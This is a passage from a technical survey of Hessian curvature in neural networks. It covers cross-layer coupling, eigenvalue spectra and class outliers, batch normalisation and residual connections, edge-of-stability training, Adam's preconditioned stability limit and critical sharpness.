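| Qwen, 0.6B, on WikiText | 28 | 0.94 ± 0.06 | 0.31 ± 0.12 |
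| DeepSeek coder, 1.3B, fine-tuned | 24 | 1.21 ± 0.15 | 0.004 ± 0.127 |

#### Is a random vector a fair test?

A random vector gives every layer's weights the same typical size, so the cross-layer terms from all the other layers add up. Suppose each of the 27 off-diagonal blocks in a row has $\rho$ times the Frobenius norm of the diagonal block. The squared relative error is then about

$$\frac{27\rho^2}{1+27\rho^2}.$$

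If the blocks between layers are only a fifth as large as the diagonal one ($\rho=0.2$), the relative error is already 0.72. The Qwen error of 0.94 corresponds to $\rho\approx0.54$, so the coupling is substantial, but the blocks between layers need not be nearly as large as those within them.

The test fairly measures how much of the matrix the approximation discards. It is less informative about how well the approximation works in practice, because optimisers and influence functions (estimates of how individual training examples affect a model) multiply gradients by an inverse, and gradients are not random vectors.

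The result for the 1.3-billion-parameter model may be mostly noise. An error of 1.21 with a cosine near zero means that the single-layer product was about 0.7 times as long as the full product and almost perpendicular to it. If the products were exact, the cross-layer terms would have to cancel the layer's own contribution along the direction of the single-layer product. Reversing the sign of $v_b$ would make the terms reinforce each other instead, so with random signs many layers should have a clearly positive cosine, but the cosines cluster around zero.

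Independent rounding noise in the two products would explain this. Pure noise of equal size would give an error of 1.41 and a cosine of 0. The products were also small, and the average difference between them was 0.004, compared with 0.08 for Qwen. Computing the same product twice with slightly different step sizes would show how much of the discrepancy is noise. The Qwen result doesn't have this problem, because its mean squared error and mean squared cosine add up to 1.00, as they should when the two contributions are unrelated.

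#### Blocks of neurons and blocks of layers

*Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It proves that parts of the Hessian become block-diagonal as the number of classes $C$ grows, and notes that $C$ is very large for language models because each token in the vocabulary is a class.

The simplest case is a linear classifier with cross-entropy loss. At random initialisation, it gives each class a probability of about $1/C$. The Hessian block for the weights of class $i$ is proportional to $p_i(1-p_i)$, and the block linking classes $i$ and $j$ to $p_ip_j$. Their ratio is roughly

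$$\frac{1/C^2}{(1/C)(1-1/C)}=\frac{1}{C-1},$$

or about 1% for 100 classes. For a network with one hidden layer, the ratio falls as $1/C$ in the output layer and as $1/\sqrt C$ in the hidden layer.

Each of their blocks contains the weights of a single hidden neuron or output class, not a whole layer, so a network with 8 hidden neurons and 100 classes has 108 blocks. According to the theorems, neurons in the same layer barely interact. Granziol and Juarev measured interactions between different layers, so both findings can be true of the same network.

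Dong and colleagues offer observations and a short calculation for the cross-layer part, but no theorem. With cross-entropy, they saw a striped pattern linking the two layers at initialisation, which faded during training. They attribute the fading to shrinking prediction errors. But smaller errors shrink only the residual term, and the Gauss-Newton matrix can also link layers. In the two-weight network, for example, the fit at $(1,1)$ is perfect, but the cross-layer entries of the Hessian are as large as the diagonal ones.

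The distinction matters because researchers have used the theory to justify ignoring cross-layer curvature. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025), a study of influence functions, cites the theory to support block-diagonal approximations for large language models, but the blocks it describes are layers or groups of layers. The theorems also apply only at random initialisation and to networks with at most one hidden layer.

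Ignoring the coupling between layers may still do little harm to optimisation. *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (2025) trains models with 150 million parameters using either the full Gauss-Newton matrix or a version that treats each layer separately. The layerwise version reached nearly the same loss at most of the batch sizes tested. At the largest batch size, 120 million tokens, it needed 1.4 times as many steps as the full version to reach a target loss, but SOAP, a strong existing optimiser, needed 3.4 times as many as the layerwise version.

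## What do the spectra of trained networks look like, and why?

Most eigenvalues of a trained classifier's Hessian lie in a narrow bulk around zero, with a few large positive outliers and a tail of negative eigenvalues. In image classifiers with 460,000 to tens of millions of weights, Ghorbani and colleagues found that more than 99.99% of the eigenvalues were close to zero. Experiments have linked the outliers to the classes in the data. Researchers have several partial explanations for the bulk and disagree about how a network's architecture affects the spectrum.

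### One outlier per class

Sagun, Bottou and LeCun described the bulk and the outliers in 2016, using exact Hessian eigenvalues of small networks. Sagun and colleagues then varied the data and the network separately. They drew training points from $k$ clusters, one per class, and trained a network with 100 inputs and two hidden layers of 30 units. For $k$ = 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, exactly $k$ eigenvalues lay above the visible gap in the spectrum. When they instead enlarged the network and kept the training set fixed at 1,000 handwritten digits, the extra weights added eigenvalues to the bulk but did not affect the large ones.

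### What changes in larger networks

Ghorbani and colleagues tracked the spectrum through training. Large negative eigenvalues dominate at initialisation. In a ResNet-32 trained on CIFAR-10, they disappeared within 400 steps, less than 1% of the run, and the spectrum's overall shape then stayed stable.

Sagun and colleagues had reported that the remaining negative eigenvalues were small. This held on CIFAR-10, where the squared negative eigenvalues added up to 0.025 and the squared positive ones to 0.179, in the normalised units that Ghorbani and colleagues use. It did not hold for a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, where the sums of squares were 0.025 for the negative eigenvalues and 0.036 for the positive ones. Their total magnitudes were 0.434 and 0.449.

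Ghorbani and colleagues suspect that the earlier finding reflects small datasets, which a network can classify perfectly. On ImageNet, even a much larger network keeps making errors. Those errors sustain the residual term $R$ and the negative curvature it produces. The positive and negative eigenvalues nearly cancel in the trace, which would make this network look almost flat.

### Where the outliers come from

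Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, found about ten outliers in the spectrum of a VGG-11 network with 28 million weights trained on ten classes. Papyan then measured the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ and the residual term $R$ separately, using a VGG-11 trained on MNIST. Removing $G$ eliminated the outliers, while removing $R$ left them in place and shrank the bulk considerably. The outliers therefore come from $G$, and much of the bulk comes from $R$.

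For cross-entropy, $G$ equals the Fisher matrix, so it is built from the gradients that each example would produce under every possible label, weighted by the network's probabilities. Papyan groups these gradients by the example's true class $c$ and the hypothetical label $c'$. With $C$ classes, this splits $G$ into four parts:

| Part of $G$ | What it contains | Eigenvalues it explains |
|---|---|---|
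| Class | the average wrong-label gradient of each true class | the $C$ outliers |
| Cross-class | how the average for each wrong label differs from its class average | a small group of $C(C-2)$ |
| Within-class | how individual examples differ from the average for their pair $(c,c')$ | the main bulk of $G$ |
| Correct-label | the average gradient of each class for its true label | $C$ eigenvalues near zero after training |

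The cross-class count is $C(C-2)$ because each of the $C$ classes has $C-1$ wrong labels, and their weighted deviations from the class average must sum to zero, which leaves $C-2$ independent deviations per class. With ten classes, the spectrum therefore has ten outliers and a group of 80 eigenvalues.

Papyan tested the attribution by removing one part at a time from the $G$ of a VGG-11 trained on 136 CIFAR-10 images per class. Removing the class part eliminated the ten outliers. Removing the cross-class part eliminated a small separate group, and removing the within-class part eliminated the main bulk. Removing the correct-label part had no clear effect.

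The cross-class group was visible only on a logarithmic scale. In Papyan's general sketch, it lies between the bulk and the outliers, but in this network it lay below the main bulk. With more training examples, it merged with the bulk, which may be why earlier studies missed it.

#### Why averages stand out

A shared gradient can produce an outlier even when it is small compared with the variation between examples. Suppose a class has 5,000 examples, and each gradient is the sum of a shared vector of length 1 and an individual vector of length 10 in a random direction. In a network with far more than 5,000 weights, the individual vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another, so each produces an eigenvalue of only about $10^2/5{,}000=0.02$. The shared vector is the same for every example, so it produces one eigenvalue of about 1, which is 50 times larger.

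In the same way, if the class averages share a component, it produces a single eigenvalue larger than the rest. Papyan attributes the top outlier to this overall average and the next $C-1$ to differences between classes. This may be why some papers count $C$ outliers and others $C-1$.

The explanation based on classes does not cover regression, where there are no classes to average over. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) also found outliers in networks with a single numerical output, and their number grew in proportion to the number of inputs.

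### Why most directions are flat

The simplest explanation for the bulk is a shortage of data, but this doesn't explain the bulk in networks trained on ImageNet. Each training example can add at most one nonzero eigenvalue to $G$ per output. With 50,000 images and ten classes, the $G$ of a VGG-11 has at most 500,000 nonzero eigenvalues, so at least 98% of its 28 million eigenvalues are exactly zero. Sagun and colleagues made this argument for networks with one output. ImageNet has more than a million images and 1,000 classes, so the limit exceeds the number of weights and doesn't require any eigenvalue to be zero, yet the bulk is still present.

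#### Redundant weights

Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann (2021), in *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps*, derived a limit that depends on the architecture. They studied deep linear networks, which multiply the input by one weight matrix after another. Let the network have $d$ inputs, $K$ outputs, $L$ weight matrices and $M$ hidden units in total, and let $q$ be the smallest width of any layer, including the input and output. If the inputs vary in all $d$ directions and the weight matrices have full rank, then under squared error

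$$\mathrm{rank}(G)=q(d+K-q),\qquad \mathrm{rank}(H)=2qM-Lq^2+q(d+K),$$

where the rank is the number of nonzero eigenvalues. They proved the formula for $G$ and a slightly higher upper limit for $H$. The formula for $H$ matched the exact rank in their experiments.

Take a network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units and ten outputs:

| Hidden width | Weights | Rank of $H$ | Rank of $G$ |
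|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,794,000 | 47,640 (2.7%) | 7,840 (0.4%) |
| 2,000 | 5,588,000 | 87,640 (1.6%) | 7,840 (0.1%) |

The rank of $G$ equals the number of entries in the 10 × 784 matrix that the whole network computes, so widening the hidden layers does not change the rank. This fits the finding that larger networks have more small eigenvalues but the same outliers. Once $R$ vanishes, the rank of $H$ falls to that of $G$.

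Networks with nonlinear activations have many tiny eigenvalues where linear ones have exact zeros. Singh and colleagues reconstructed the Hessian of a small network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. They used only as many top eigenvectors as their formula for linear networks predicts, and the error was 0.002%. Their proof for nonlinear networks is much weaker. For one hidden layer of ReLU units, it guarantees about one zero eigenvalue of $G$ per active hidden unit. With 784 inputs, 1,000 active hidden units and ten outputs, that is about 1,000 of 794,000 eigenvalues.

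#### Symmetry

A ReLU unit has such a flat direction because doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the network's function unchanged. Arjevani argues that less obvious symmetries of the Hessian itself explain both the bulk and the outliers. Suppose an orthogonal matrix $P$, such as one that swaps two weights, leaves the Hessian unchanged, so that $P^{\top}HP=H$. If $Hv=\lambda v$, then

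$$H(Pv)=P(Hv)=\lambda(Pv).$$

The vector $Pv$ is also an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$. Unless $P$ only rescales $v$, the eigenvalue appears at least twice. A large group of symmetries can therefore make thousands of eigenvalues equal, including those at zero.

Trained networks rarely have exact symmetries of this kind. Arjevani starts from a nearby idealised case that has them, then restores the original network and tracks how the equal eigenvalues separate. One example is an 18-weight network that separates two clusters of points. Without the two bias weights in its last layer, it has 16 eigenvalues, of which ten are zero and the rest form three equal pairs. Restoring the biases gives 12 zeros, one equal pair and four single eigenvalues. The largest pair becomes the two isolated outliers expected from Sagun's experiments. With 15 clusters, an eigenvalue that appears 14 times splits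 into 14 outliers.

This account works for very small networks, regression and unlimited data, where the other explanations have trouble. It does not yet explain a bulk containing 99.99% of the eigenvalues. In Arjevani's regression example with ten inputs and two hidden layers of ten units, symmetry and related arguments guarantee that 120 of the 231 eigenvalues are zero. Wider networks have additional flat directions, but the detailed proofs cover three-layer ReLU networks on artificial data, and the applications to deeper networks are mostly brief sketches.

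Arjevani also shows that automatic differentiation misses some of the curvature in ReLU networks. The function $\max(0,x-w)$ is a straight line in $w$ on either side of its kink, so automatic differentiation returns a second derivative of zero for almost every input $x$. But the function's average over normally distributed inputs is smooth, with a second derivative of 0.40 at $w=0$. This curvature comes from inputs that cross the kink as $w$ changes. Using more samples does not recover it, because each one still contributes zero. The missing curvature belongs to $R$, so omitting it could affect the measured bulk and negative tail but not $G$.

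### Is the spectrum a power law?

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning*, describe the positive eigenvalues with a single formula. If $\lambda_k$ is the $k$-th largest, then

$$\lambda_k\approx\lambda_1k^{-s},$$

with $s$ close to 1. The second eigenvalue is about half the first, the tenth about a tenth, and so on. On a plot with two logarithmic axes, the eigenvalues fall on a straight line. *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure* also reports a power law.

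Xie and colleagues tested the power-law fit on roughly the top 1,000 Hessian eigenvalues of LeNet, a small image classifier. They measured the largest difference between the measured and fitted cumulative distributions, and rejected the power law if it exceeded 0.043. On MNIST, the difference was 0.080 before training and 0.009 after. Networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 also passed the test, with $s$ between 1.03 and 1.10.

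The power law fails when a network has too few weights for the task or is trained with large batches. On MNIST, the spectrum passed the test for a power law at a batch size of 640 but failed at 768. Fitting wrong labels also made the spectrum less like a power law.

#### Can both descriptions be right?

A power-law spectrum looks like a bulk with outliers. With $s=1$ and ten million weights, all but 1,000 eigenvalues (99.99%) are less than a thousandth of $\lambda_1$, while the top few are widely spaced. An ordinary histogram would show a spike near zero and some isolated points, even though no boundary separates them.

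With ten classes, the class account predicts a gap after about the tenth eigenvalue, whereas the power law makes the tenth only 10% larger than the eleventh. Xie and colleagues report that about ten eigenvalues deviate slightly from the power-law line, as one would expect if the spectrum combined class outliers with a power-law bulk.

Their test could not detect such outliers, because ten eigenvalues are only 1% of the top 1,000. Moving all ten changes the cumulative distribution by at most 0.01, well below the threshold of 0.043. The test is also lenient because its threshold is meant for a curve chosen in advance, but the exponent was fitted to the same eigenvalues. A better check would be whether about 100 eigenvalues deviate from the fitted line on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

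The law cannot describe the whole spectrum either, because it does not allow negative or zero eigenvalues. It is best read as a summary of how the larger positive eigenvalues decay.

Xie and colleagues explain it with a maximum-entropy argument. They look for the density $p(\lambda)$ that is as spread out as possible while also favouring flat minima:

$$\text{maximise}\quad -\int p\ln p\,d\lambda-b\int p\ln\lambda\,d\lambda .$$

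The solution is the power law $p(\lambda)\propto\lambda^{-b}$, with $s=1/(b-1)$. The constant $b$ is free, so the argument gives the form of the law but does not predict $s\approx1$. It also assumes that training reaches a kind of equilibrium, which Xie and colleagues acknowledge is disputed.

### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network to a standard mean and variance, usually computed from the current training batch. Ghorbani and colleagues added it to some networks and removed it from others. The largest eigenvalues were much farther from the bulk of the spectrum without batch normalisation than with it. This result held for ResNet-32 and VGG on CIFAR-10 and for ResNet-18 on ImageNet.

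They measured the separation by dividing $\lambda_{\max}$ by the $K$-th largest eigenvalue, where $K$ is the number of classes. The ratio is useful because batch normalisation makes raw eigenvalues depend on the scale of the weights. Doubling the weights that feed a normalised layer leaves the network's function essentially unchanged but divides the curvature of the loss with respect to those weights by four.

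#### Similar largest eigenvalues, different speeds

To test whether outliers slow training, Ghorbani and colleagues trained two versions of ResNet-32 with batch normalisation. One computed the mean and variance from each batch, as usual, and the other from the whole dataset. The whole-dataset version had strong outliers and trained much more slowly, although the two had roughly the same $\lambda_{\max}$ throughout training.

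Training speed therefore depends on how the other eigenvalues compare with the largest, not on the largest alone. On a convex quadratic loss, gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the error along each eigenvector by $1-\eta\lambda_i$ at every step, and it diverges if $\eta$ exceeds $2/\lambda_{\max}$. This limit on $\eta$ makes progress slow in any direction whose eigenvalue is small compared with $\lambda_{\max}$. But the experiment does not prove that outliers caused the slowdown, because changing how the network computes its averages also changes the gradients.

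#### A different result in shallow networks

Yao and colleagues trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 with and without batch normalisation and found that its effect on raw curvature depends on depth. At depth 20, removing batch normalisation lowered the trace and reduced the largest eigenvalue from about 150 to 100. At depth 32, removing it raised the trace from about 2,000 to 10,000. These results are compatible with those of Ghorbani and colleagues, since $\lambda_{\max}$ can fall while its ratio to the other eigenvalues rises.

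The test accuracies from the same experiments complicate the comparison:

| CIFAR-10 accuracy | Depth 20 | Depth 32 | Depth 38 | Depth 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet | 92.01% | 92.05% | 92.37% | 93.59% |
| No batch normalisation | 87.27% | 66.57% | 53.65% | could not train |
| No residual connections | 90.66% | 89.80% | 88.92% | 87.38% |

Without batch normalisation, the deeper networks barely learned the task, so their high curvature may be a result of the failed training rather than its cause.

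### Do residual connections smooth the loss?

Residual connections, which are unrelated to the residual term $R$, add a layer's input to its output. Influential loss-surface plots by Hao Li and others suggested that these connections make the surface much smoother. Spectral measurements have given conflicting results. Yao and colleagues found that removing the connections generally slightly increased the trace, the largest eigenvalue and the range of the spectrum at depths of 20 to 56. Ghorbani and colleagues found that removing them from a ResNet-32 moved all the eigenvalues substantially towards zero.

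The evidence from Yao and colleagues is broader because they followed networks of four depths throughout training and repeated the experiment on CIFAR-100, whereas Ghorbani and colleagues show one network at step 40,000. The learning rate in Ghorbani and colleagues' ResNet-32 run dropped at that same step, which shrank the large eigenvalues, so the timing of the measurement could matter.

Neither comparison is conclusive. Both use raw eigenvalues, which depend on the scale of the weights when a network has batch normalisation. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, the versions without residual connections were also less accurate, by 6 percentage points at depth 56. A fairer test would compare networks at the same training loss, using a measure unaffected by rescaling the weights.

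### Does learning happen in the outlier directions?

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer reported in 2018 that the gradient lies mostly in the few directions with the largest eigenvalues. Ghorbani and colleagues reproduced this in a ResNet-32 without batch normalisation, where the top ten eigenvectors accounted for almost all of the gradient's squared length. With batch normalisation, the concentration was much weaker.

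The title of the 2018 paper, *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, suggests that training needs only these directions. A loss with two weights shows why that does not follow. Let

$$L=\tfrac12(100a^2+b^2),$$

and start at $a=0.1$, $b=1$. Each weight contributes 0.5 to the loss. The gradient is $(10,1)$, so 99% of its squared length lies along the steep direction $a$. The displacement from the minimum is $(0.1,1)$, and 99% of its squared length lies along the flat direction $b$. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step removes the whole error in $a$. Reducing the loss from $b$ tenfold takes 115 steps.

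In this example the gradient turns towards $b$ as soon as $a$ reaches zero. In real training, the random choice of examples in each batch keeps pushing the weights away from the minimum along steep directions, so the gradient can stay concentrated in those directions. Ghorbani and colleagues found the same effect in a simple quadratic model with noisy gradients.

Their measurements on ResNet-32 also match the rest of the example. Without batch normalisation, eigenvalues close to zero accounted for almost half of the spectrum's total magnitude, so the flat directions together matter to the loss. The gradient was almost perpendicular to the path from the current weights to the final ones.

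Song, Ahn and Yun tested the idea directly in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* (2024). The training loss stopped falling when they kept only the part of each update along the top eigenvectors, but training worked about as well as usual when they removed that part.

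## What does the largest eigenvalue say about training?

The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, $\lambda_{\max}$, determines how large a learning rate gradient descent can use before its steps overshoot by increasing amounts. In many networks, training raises $\lambda_{\max}$ until the learning rate in use is at that limit. A large value in a finished network may therefore reflect little more than a small learning rate.

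### The stability limit

Take a loss with one weight, $L=\tfrac12\lambda w^2$, where $\lambda>0$. Its gradient is $\lambda w$, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$w-\eta\lambda w=(1-\eta\lambda)\,w .$$

Repeated steps shrink $w$ only if $|1-\eta\lambda|<1$, which means $\lambda<2/\eta$. With $\eta=0.05$ the limit is 40.

| Curvature $\lambda$ | Factor $1-\eta\lambda$ | What happens to $w$ |
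|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | halves at every step |
| 20 | 0 | reaches the minimum in one step |
| 35 | −0.75 | overshoots, but by less each time |
| 40 | −1 | jumps between two points forever |
| 41 | −1.05 | overshoots by 5% more each time |

On a quadratic loss with many weights, the same limit applies along each eigenvector, so gradient descent diverges if even one eigenvalue exceeds $2/\eta$.

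Momentum, which adds a fraction $\beta$ of the previous step to each new one, changes the limit. The limit is $(2+2\beta)/\eta$ for the standard (Polyak) form, or 76 with $\eta=0.05$ and $\beta=0.9$. With the same values, it is about 27 for Nesterov's variant, which evaluates the gradient slightly ahead of the current weights.

### Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) tracked $\lambda_{\max}$ during full-batch gradient descent, which computes every gradient from the whole training set. Its main example was a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With squared error and a learning rate too small for the stability limit to matter, $\lambda_{\max}$ dipped briefly at the start and then rose for the rest of training. The paper calls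 this rise progressive sharpening.

With $\eta=0.01$, $\lambda_{\max}$ rose to the limit of 200. The weights then began to oscillate along the top eigenvector, as the quadratic calculation predicts, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked. But training did not diverge. It entered a regime called the edge of stability, in which $\lambda_{\max}$ stayed at or just above 200 and the loss kept falling overall despite frequent short rises.

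Cohen and colleagues found the same pattern in convolutional networks, a deep linear network and a small transformer. With momentum, $\lambda_{\max}$ settled near the limit for momentum. In the main example, the next five eigenvalues also rose and levelled off, so the learning rate can restrict several outlier eigenvalues at once.

Keeping $\lambda_{\max}$ below the limit can make training much slower, as a VGG network with batch normalisation shows. In an approximation of training with infinitely small steps, its $\lambda_{\max}$ rose from 6.4 to 2,228. Keeping ordinary gradient descent below the limit throughout would take a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,600 steps. With a learning rate of 0.16, for which the limit is 12.5, the network trained in 329 steps.

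*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) does not explain what causes progressive sharpening, the rise in $\lambda_{\max}$ during training. The effect was weaker in wide or shallow networks and on small or easy datasets. With cross-entropy, $\lambda_{\max}$ also tended to fall near the end of training, because the loss curves less as predictions become more confident. In the two-class case, this curvature is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. It drops from 0.09 to 0.0099 as $p$ rises from 0.9 to 0.99. With this factor removed, the largest eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton matrix kept rising. A low final $\lambda_{\max}$ can therefore be a sign of confident predictions.

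### Why training does not diverge

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, use the third derivatives of the loss to explain how training can continue above the limit without diverging. A quadratic loss cannot explain this because its curvature is the same everywhere. In a valley that narrows towards one end, the walls are steeper at the narrow end, so the downhill direction from a point on the wall leads partly towards the wide end. Weights that bounce between the walls therefore drift towards lower curvature.

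Let $x$ be the displacement along the top eigenvector and $y$ the amount by which $\lambda_{\max}$ exceeds $2/\eta$. In simplified form, the two change together as

$$x_{t+1}\approx-(1+\eta y_t)\,x_t,\qquad y_{t+1}\approx y_t+\eta\Big(\alpha-\tfrac{\beta}{2}x_t^2\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength of progressive sharpening, and $\beta$ (no longer the momentum) is the squared length of the gradient of $\lambda_{\max}$ with respect to the weights. The equations produce a cycle:

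1. While $x$ is small, $\lambda_{\max}$ rises by about $\eta\alpha$ per step.
2. Once $y$ is positive, $x$ changes sign at every step and grows.
3. When $x^2$ exceeds $2\alpha/\beta$, the second term wins and $\lambda_{\max}$ falls.
4. Once $y$ is negative, the oscillation dies down and the cycle starts again.

The two-weight network from the first section shows the restoring part of this cycle exactly. At its minima, where $w_1w_2=1$, $\lambda_{\max}$ equals $w_1^2+w_2^2$. One step of gradient descent multiplies $w_1^2-w_2^2$ by $1-\eta^2e^2$, where $e=w_1w_2-1$ is the current error. If the steps are not too large, every oscillation makes the two weights more equal in size, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is lowest at the minimum where they are equal.

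With $\eta=0.5$ the limit is 4, and the minimum at $(2,\,0.5)$ is unstable because $\lambda_{\max}$ there is 4.25. When training starts nearby at $(2,\,0.55)$, the error alternates in sign ($0.10,\,-0.11,\,0.12,\,-0.13$) and grows to about 0.20 in size by the eleventh step. The error then shrinks, and the weights settle near $(1.86,\,0.54)$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is about 3.8. This network has no progressive sharpening to raise $\lambda_{\max}$ again, so the cycle does not repeat.

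Damian and colleagues conclude that gradient descent at the edge of stability approximately minimises the loss subject to $\lambda_{\max}\le2/\eta$. Their analysis assumes that progressive sharpening occurs and that only one eigenvalue exceeds $2/\eta$ at a time. The second assumption seems to conflict with the runs in which several eigenvalues levelled off near $2/\eta$.

### Adam has a different limit

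Adam, a standard optimiser for language models, divides each weight's step by a running root-mean-square of its recent gradients. If $P$ is the diagonal matrix of these divisors, stability depends on the largest eigenvalue of the preconditioned Hessian, $P^{-1/2}HP^{-1/2}$. For example, $H=\mathrm{diag}(100,1)$ and $P=\mathrm{diag}(10,0.1)$ give $\mathrm{diag}(10,10)$. Both directions are equally close to the stability limit, although the first has 100 times the curvature of the second.

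In full-batch training with Adam, Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, found that this preconditioned eigenvalue typically settles near

$$\frac{2+2\beta_1}{(1-\beta_1)\,\eta},$$

where $\beta_1$ is Adam's momentum setting. This is the Polyak limit divided by $1-\beta_1$, because Adam averages past gradients instead of adding them up. With the common choice $\beta_1=0.9$, the limit is $38/\eta$. At extremely small learning rates the eigenvalue sometimes levelled off below it.

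The ordinary $\lambda_{\max}$ usually keeps rising. Suppose the steeper curvature in the example doubles to 200. The oscillation enlarges that weight's gradients, which increases its divisor. Once the divisor reaches 20, the preconditioned eigenvalue is back at 10. Fixed divisors cannot adjust. In an experiment that took the divisors from the middle of one run and held them constant in a new one, the ordinary $\lambda_{\max}$ mostly stopped rising at the edge of stability.

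Networks trained with Adam can therefore have a much larger $\lambda_{\max}$ than networks trained with plain gradient descent. Cohen and colleagues cite an earlier measurement in which a VGG trained with an adaptive optimiser had 40 times the $\lambda_{\max}$ of one trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each gradient from a small random batch.

The preconditioned eigenvalue also helps diagnose instability. In a one-dimensional test, *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) accurately predicted loss spikes from when this eigenvalue, adjusted for momentum, crossed $2/\eta$.

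### What changes with small batches

With SGD, $\lambda_{\max}$ need not settle at a fixed value. In the 2021 experiments by Cohen and colleagues, it showed the familiar rise to $2/\eta$ with large batches and took lower values with smaller ones. In one cross-entropy run with eight images per batch, $\lambda_{\max}$ fell through most of training. The network classified only 66% of its training images correctly when the fall began, so confident predictions do not explain it.

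A one-weight model shows why noise can lower the limit. Suppose every batch has its minimum at $w=0$, but the curvature varies between batches with mean $\lambda$ and variance $s^2$. One step multiplies the average of $w^2$ by $(1-\eta\lambda)^2+\eta^2s^2$, which is below 1 only if

$$\lambda+\frac{s^2}{\lambda}<\frac2\eta .$$

With $\eta=0.05$ and $\lambda=30$, full-batch training is stable because $\lambda$ is below $2/\eta=40$. If batches of 8 give $s^2=600$, the left side of the stability condition, $\lambda+s^2/\lambda$, is 50 and training is unstable. Batches of 32 cut the variance to 150 and the left side to 35, which makes training stable. This calculation assumes that all batches share a minimum, which real batches do not. Cohen and colleagues saw no evidence that a stability formula published in 2020 predicts where $\lambda_{\max}$ settles under SGD.

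They did find signs of a similar balance in a network trained with $\eta=0.01$ and batches of 32. A typical step raised the expected training loss at some points in training and lowered it at others. A step with half the batch size would consistently have raised it, and one with twice the batch size would consistently have lowered it.

Small batches do not always favour flat solutions. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) studies deep linear networks with noisy labels, measuring curvature by the trace. It models SGD as minimising the loss plus a penalty on the average squared length of the batch gradients. In two-layer networks with label noise that is independent of the inputs, the effect of this penalty depends on how the noise is spread across the outputs. If the noise is equally strong and uncorrelated across all outputs, the penalty at a minimum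 is proportional to the trace, so SGD favours the flattest minimum. If the noise is concentrated in one output, the penalty barely constrains the weights that feed the others, and SGD can converge to a much sharper minimum.

Xu and colleagues also found that uneven label noise led to a larger trace in nonlinear networks, including transformers. Their theory applies in the limit of small learning rates, so it describes a slow drift among solutions rather than the instability at $2/\eta$.

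### The learning rate leaves its mark

In full-batch training at the edge of stability, doubling the learning rate halves $\lambda_{\max}$. Cohen and colleagues showed this inverse relationship in a single network, which they trained with $\eta=2/200$ until $\lambda_{\max}$ reached 200. When they cut the rate to $2/300$, $\lambda_{\max}$ immediately began to climb and stopped at the new limit of 300, a 50% increase with the same architecture and data.

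Multiplying $\lambda_{\max}$ by the learning rate helps to show whether the learning rate fixed its value. For full-batch gradient descent without momentum, a product close to 2 suggests that it did. A much smaller product points to other causes, such as an easy task, small batches or confident predictions. For Adam with $\beta_1=0.9$, the product uses the largest eigenvalue of the preconditioned Hessian instead, and the corresponding sign is a value close to 38.

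The product is harder to interpret when the learning rate shrinks towards zero during training, as it often does. The limit then rises without bound, and the final $\lambda_{\max}$ depends on how long the network trained at each rate. Any study of whether $\lambda_{\max}$ predicts test error also has to account for the learning rate, which can affect both.

### Critical sharpness

The stability limit also works in reverse, because the learning rate at which a step starts to raise the loss gives an estimate of curvature. Kalra and colleagues take the direction $\Delta$ of the next training step and define the critical learning rate $\eta_c$ as the smallest $\eta$ for which

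$$L(w-\eta\Delta)>L(w).$$

The critical sharpness is $\lambda_c=2/\eta_c$. A line search finds it:

1. Start from a guess for $\eta$. Double it while the loss stays below its current value, or halve it while the loss stays above. This brackets $\eta_c$ between two values.
2. Test the midpoint of the bracket and keep the half that contains $\eta_c$. Repeat until the bracket's width is at most a sixteenth of its upper end.

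If the previous estimate serves as the first guess, the search takes about five or six forward passes.

#### An average weighted by the gradient

For plain gradient descent, $\Delta$ is the gradient $g$. Under the quadratic approximation, the loss starts to rise when $\eta$ exceeds $2g^{\top}g/g^{\top}Hg$, so

$$\lambda_c\approx\frac{g^{\top}Hg}{g^{\top}g}=\frac{\sum_ic_i^2\lambda_i}{\sum_ic_i^2}\le\lambda_{\max},$$

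where $c_i$ is the component of the gradient along the $i$-th eigenvector. For Adam without momentum, the same formula holds with the preconditioned Hessian and gradient.

Critical sharpness can therefore change even when the Hessian does not. On the loss $\tfrac12(100a^2+b^2)$ from the previous section, $\lambda_{\max}$ is 100 everywhere. At $(a,b)=(0.1,\,1)$ the gradient is $(10,1)$ and $\lambda_c$ is 99, but at $(0.01,\,1)$ the gradient is $(1,1)$ and $\lambda_c$ is 50.5.

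Kalra and colleagues saw this difference in a four-layer network they trained on CIFAR-10 with full batches. While $\lambda_{\max}$ rose steadily, $\lambda_c$ stayed nearly constant and then jumped to the stability limit. With smaller batches, both rose gradually. In a transformer with about 100 million weights trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights at each step, $\lambda_c$ followed the preconditioned eigenvalue closely but stayed somewhat lower.

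#### OLMo-2 7B

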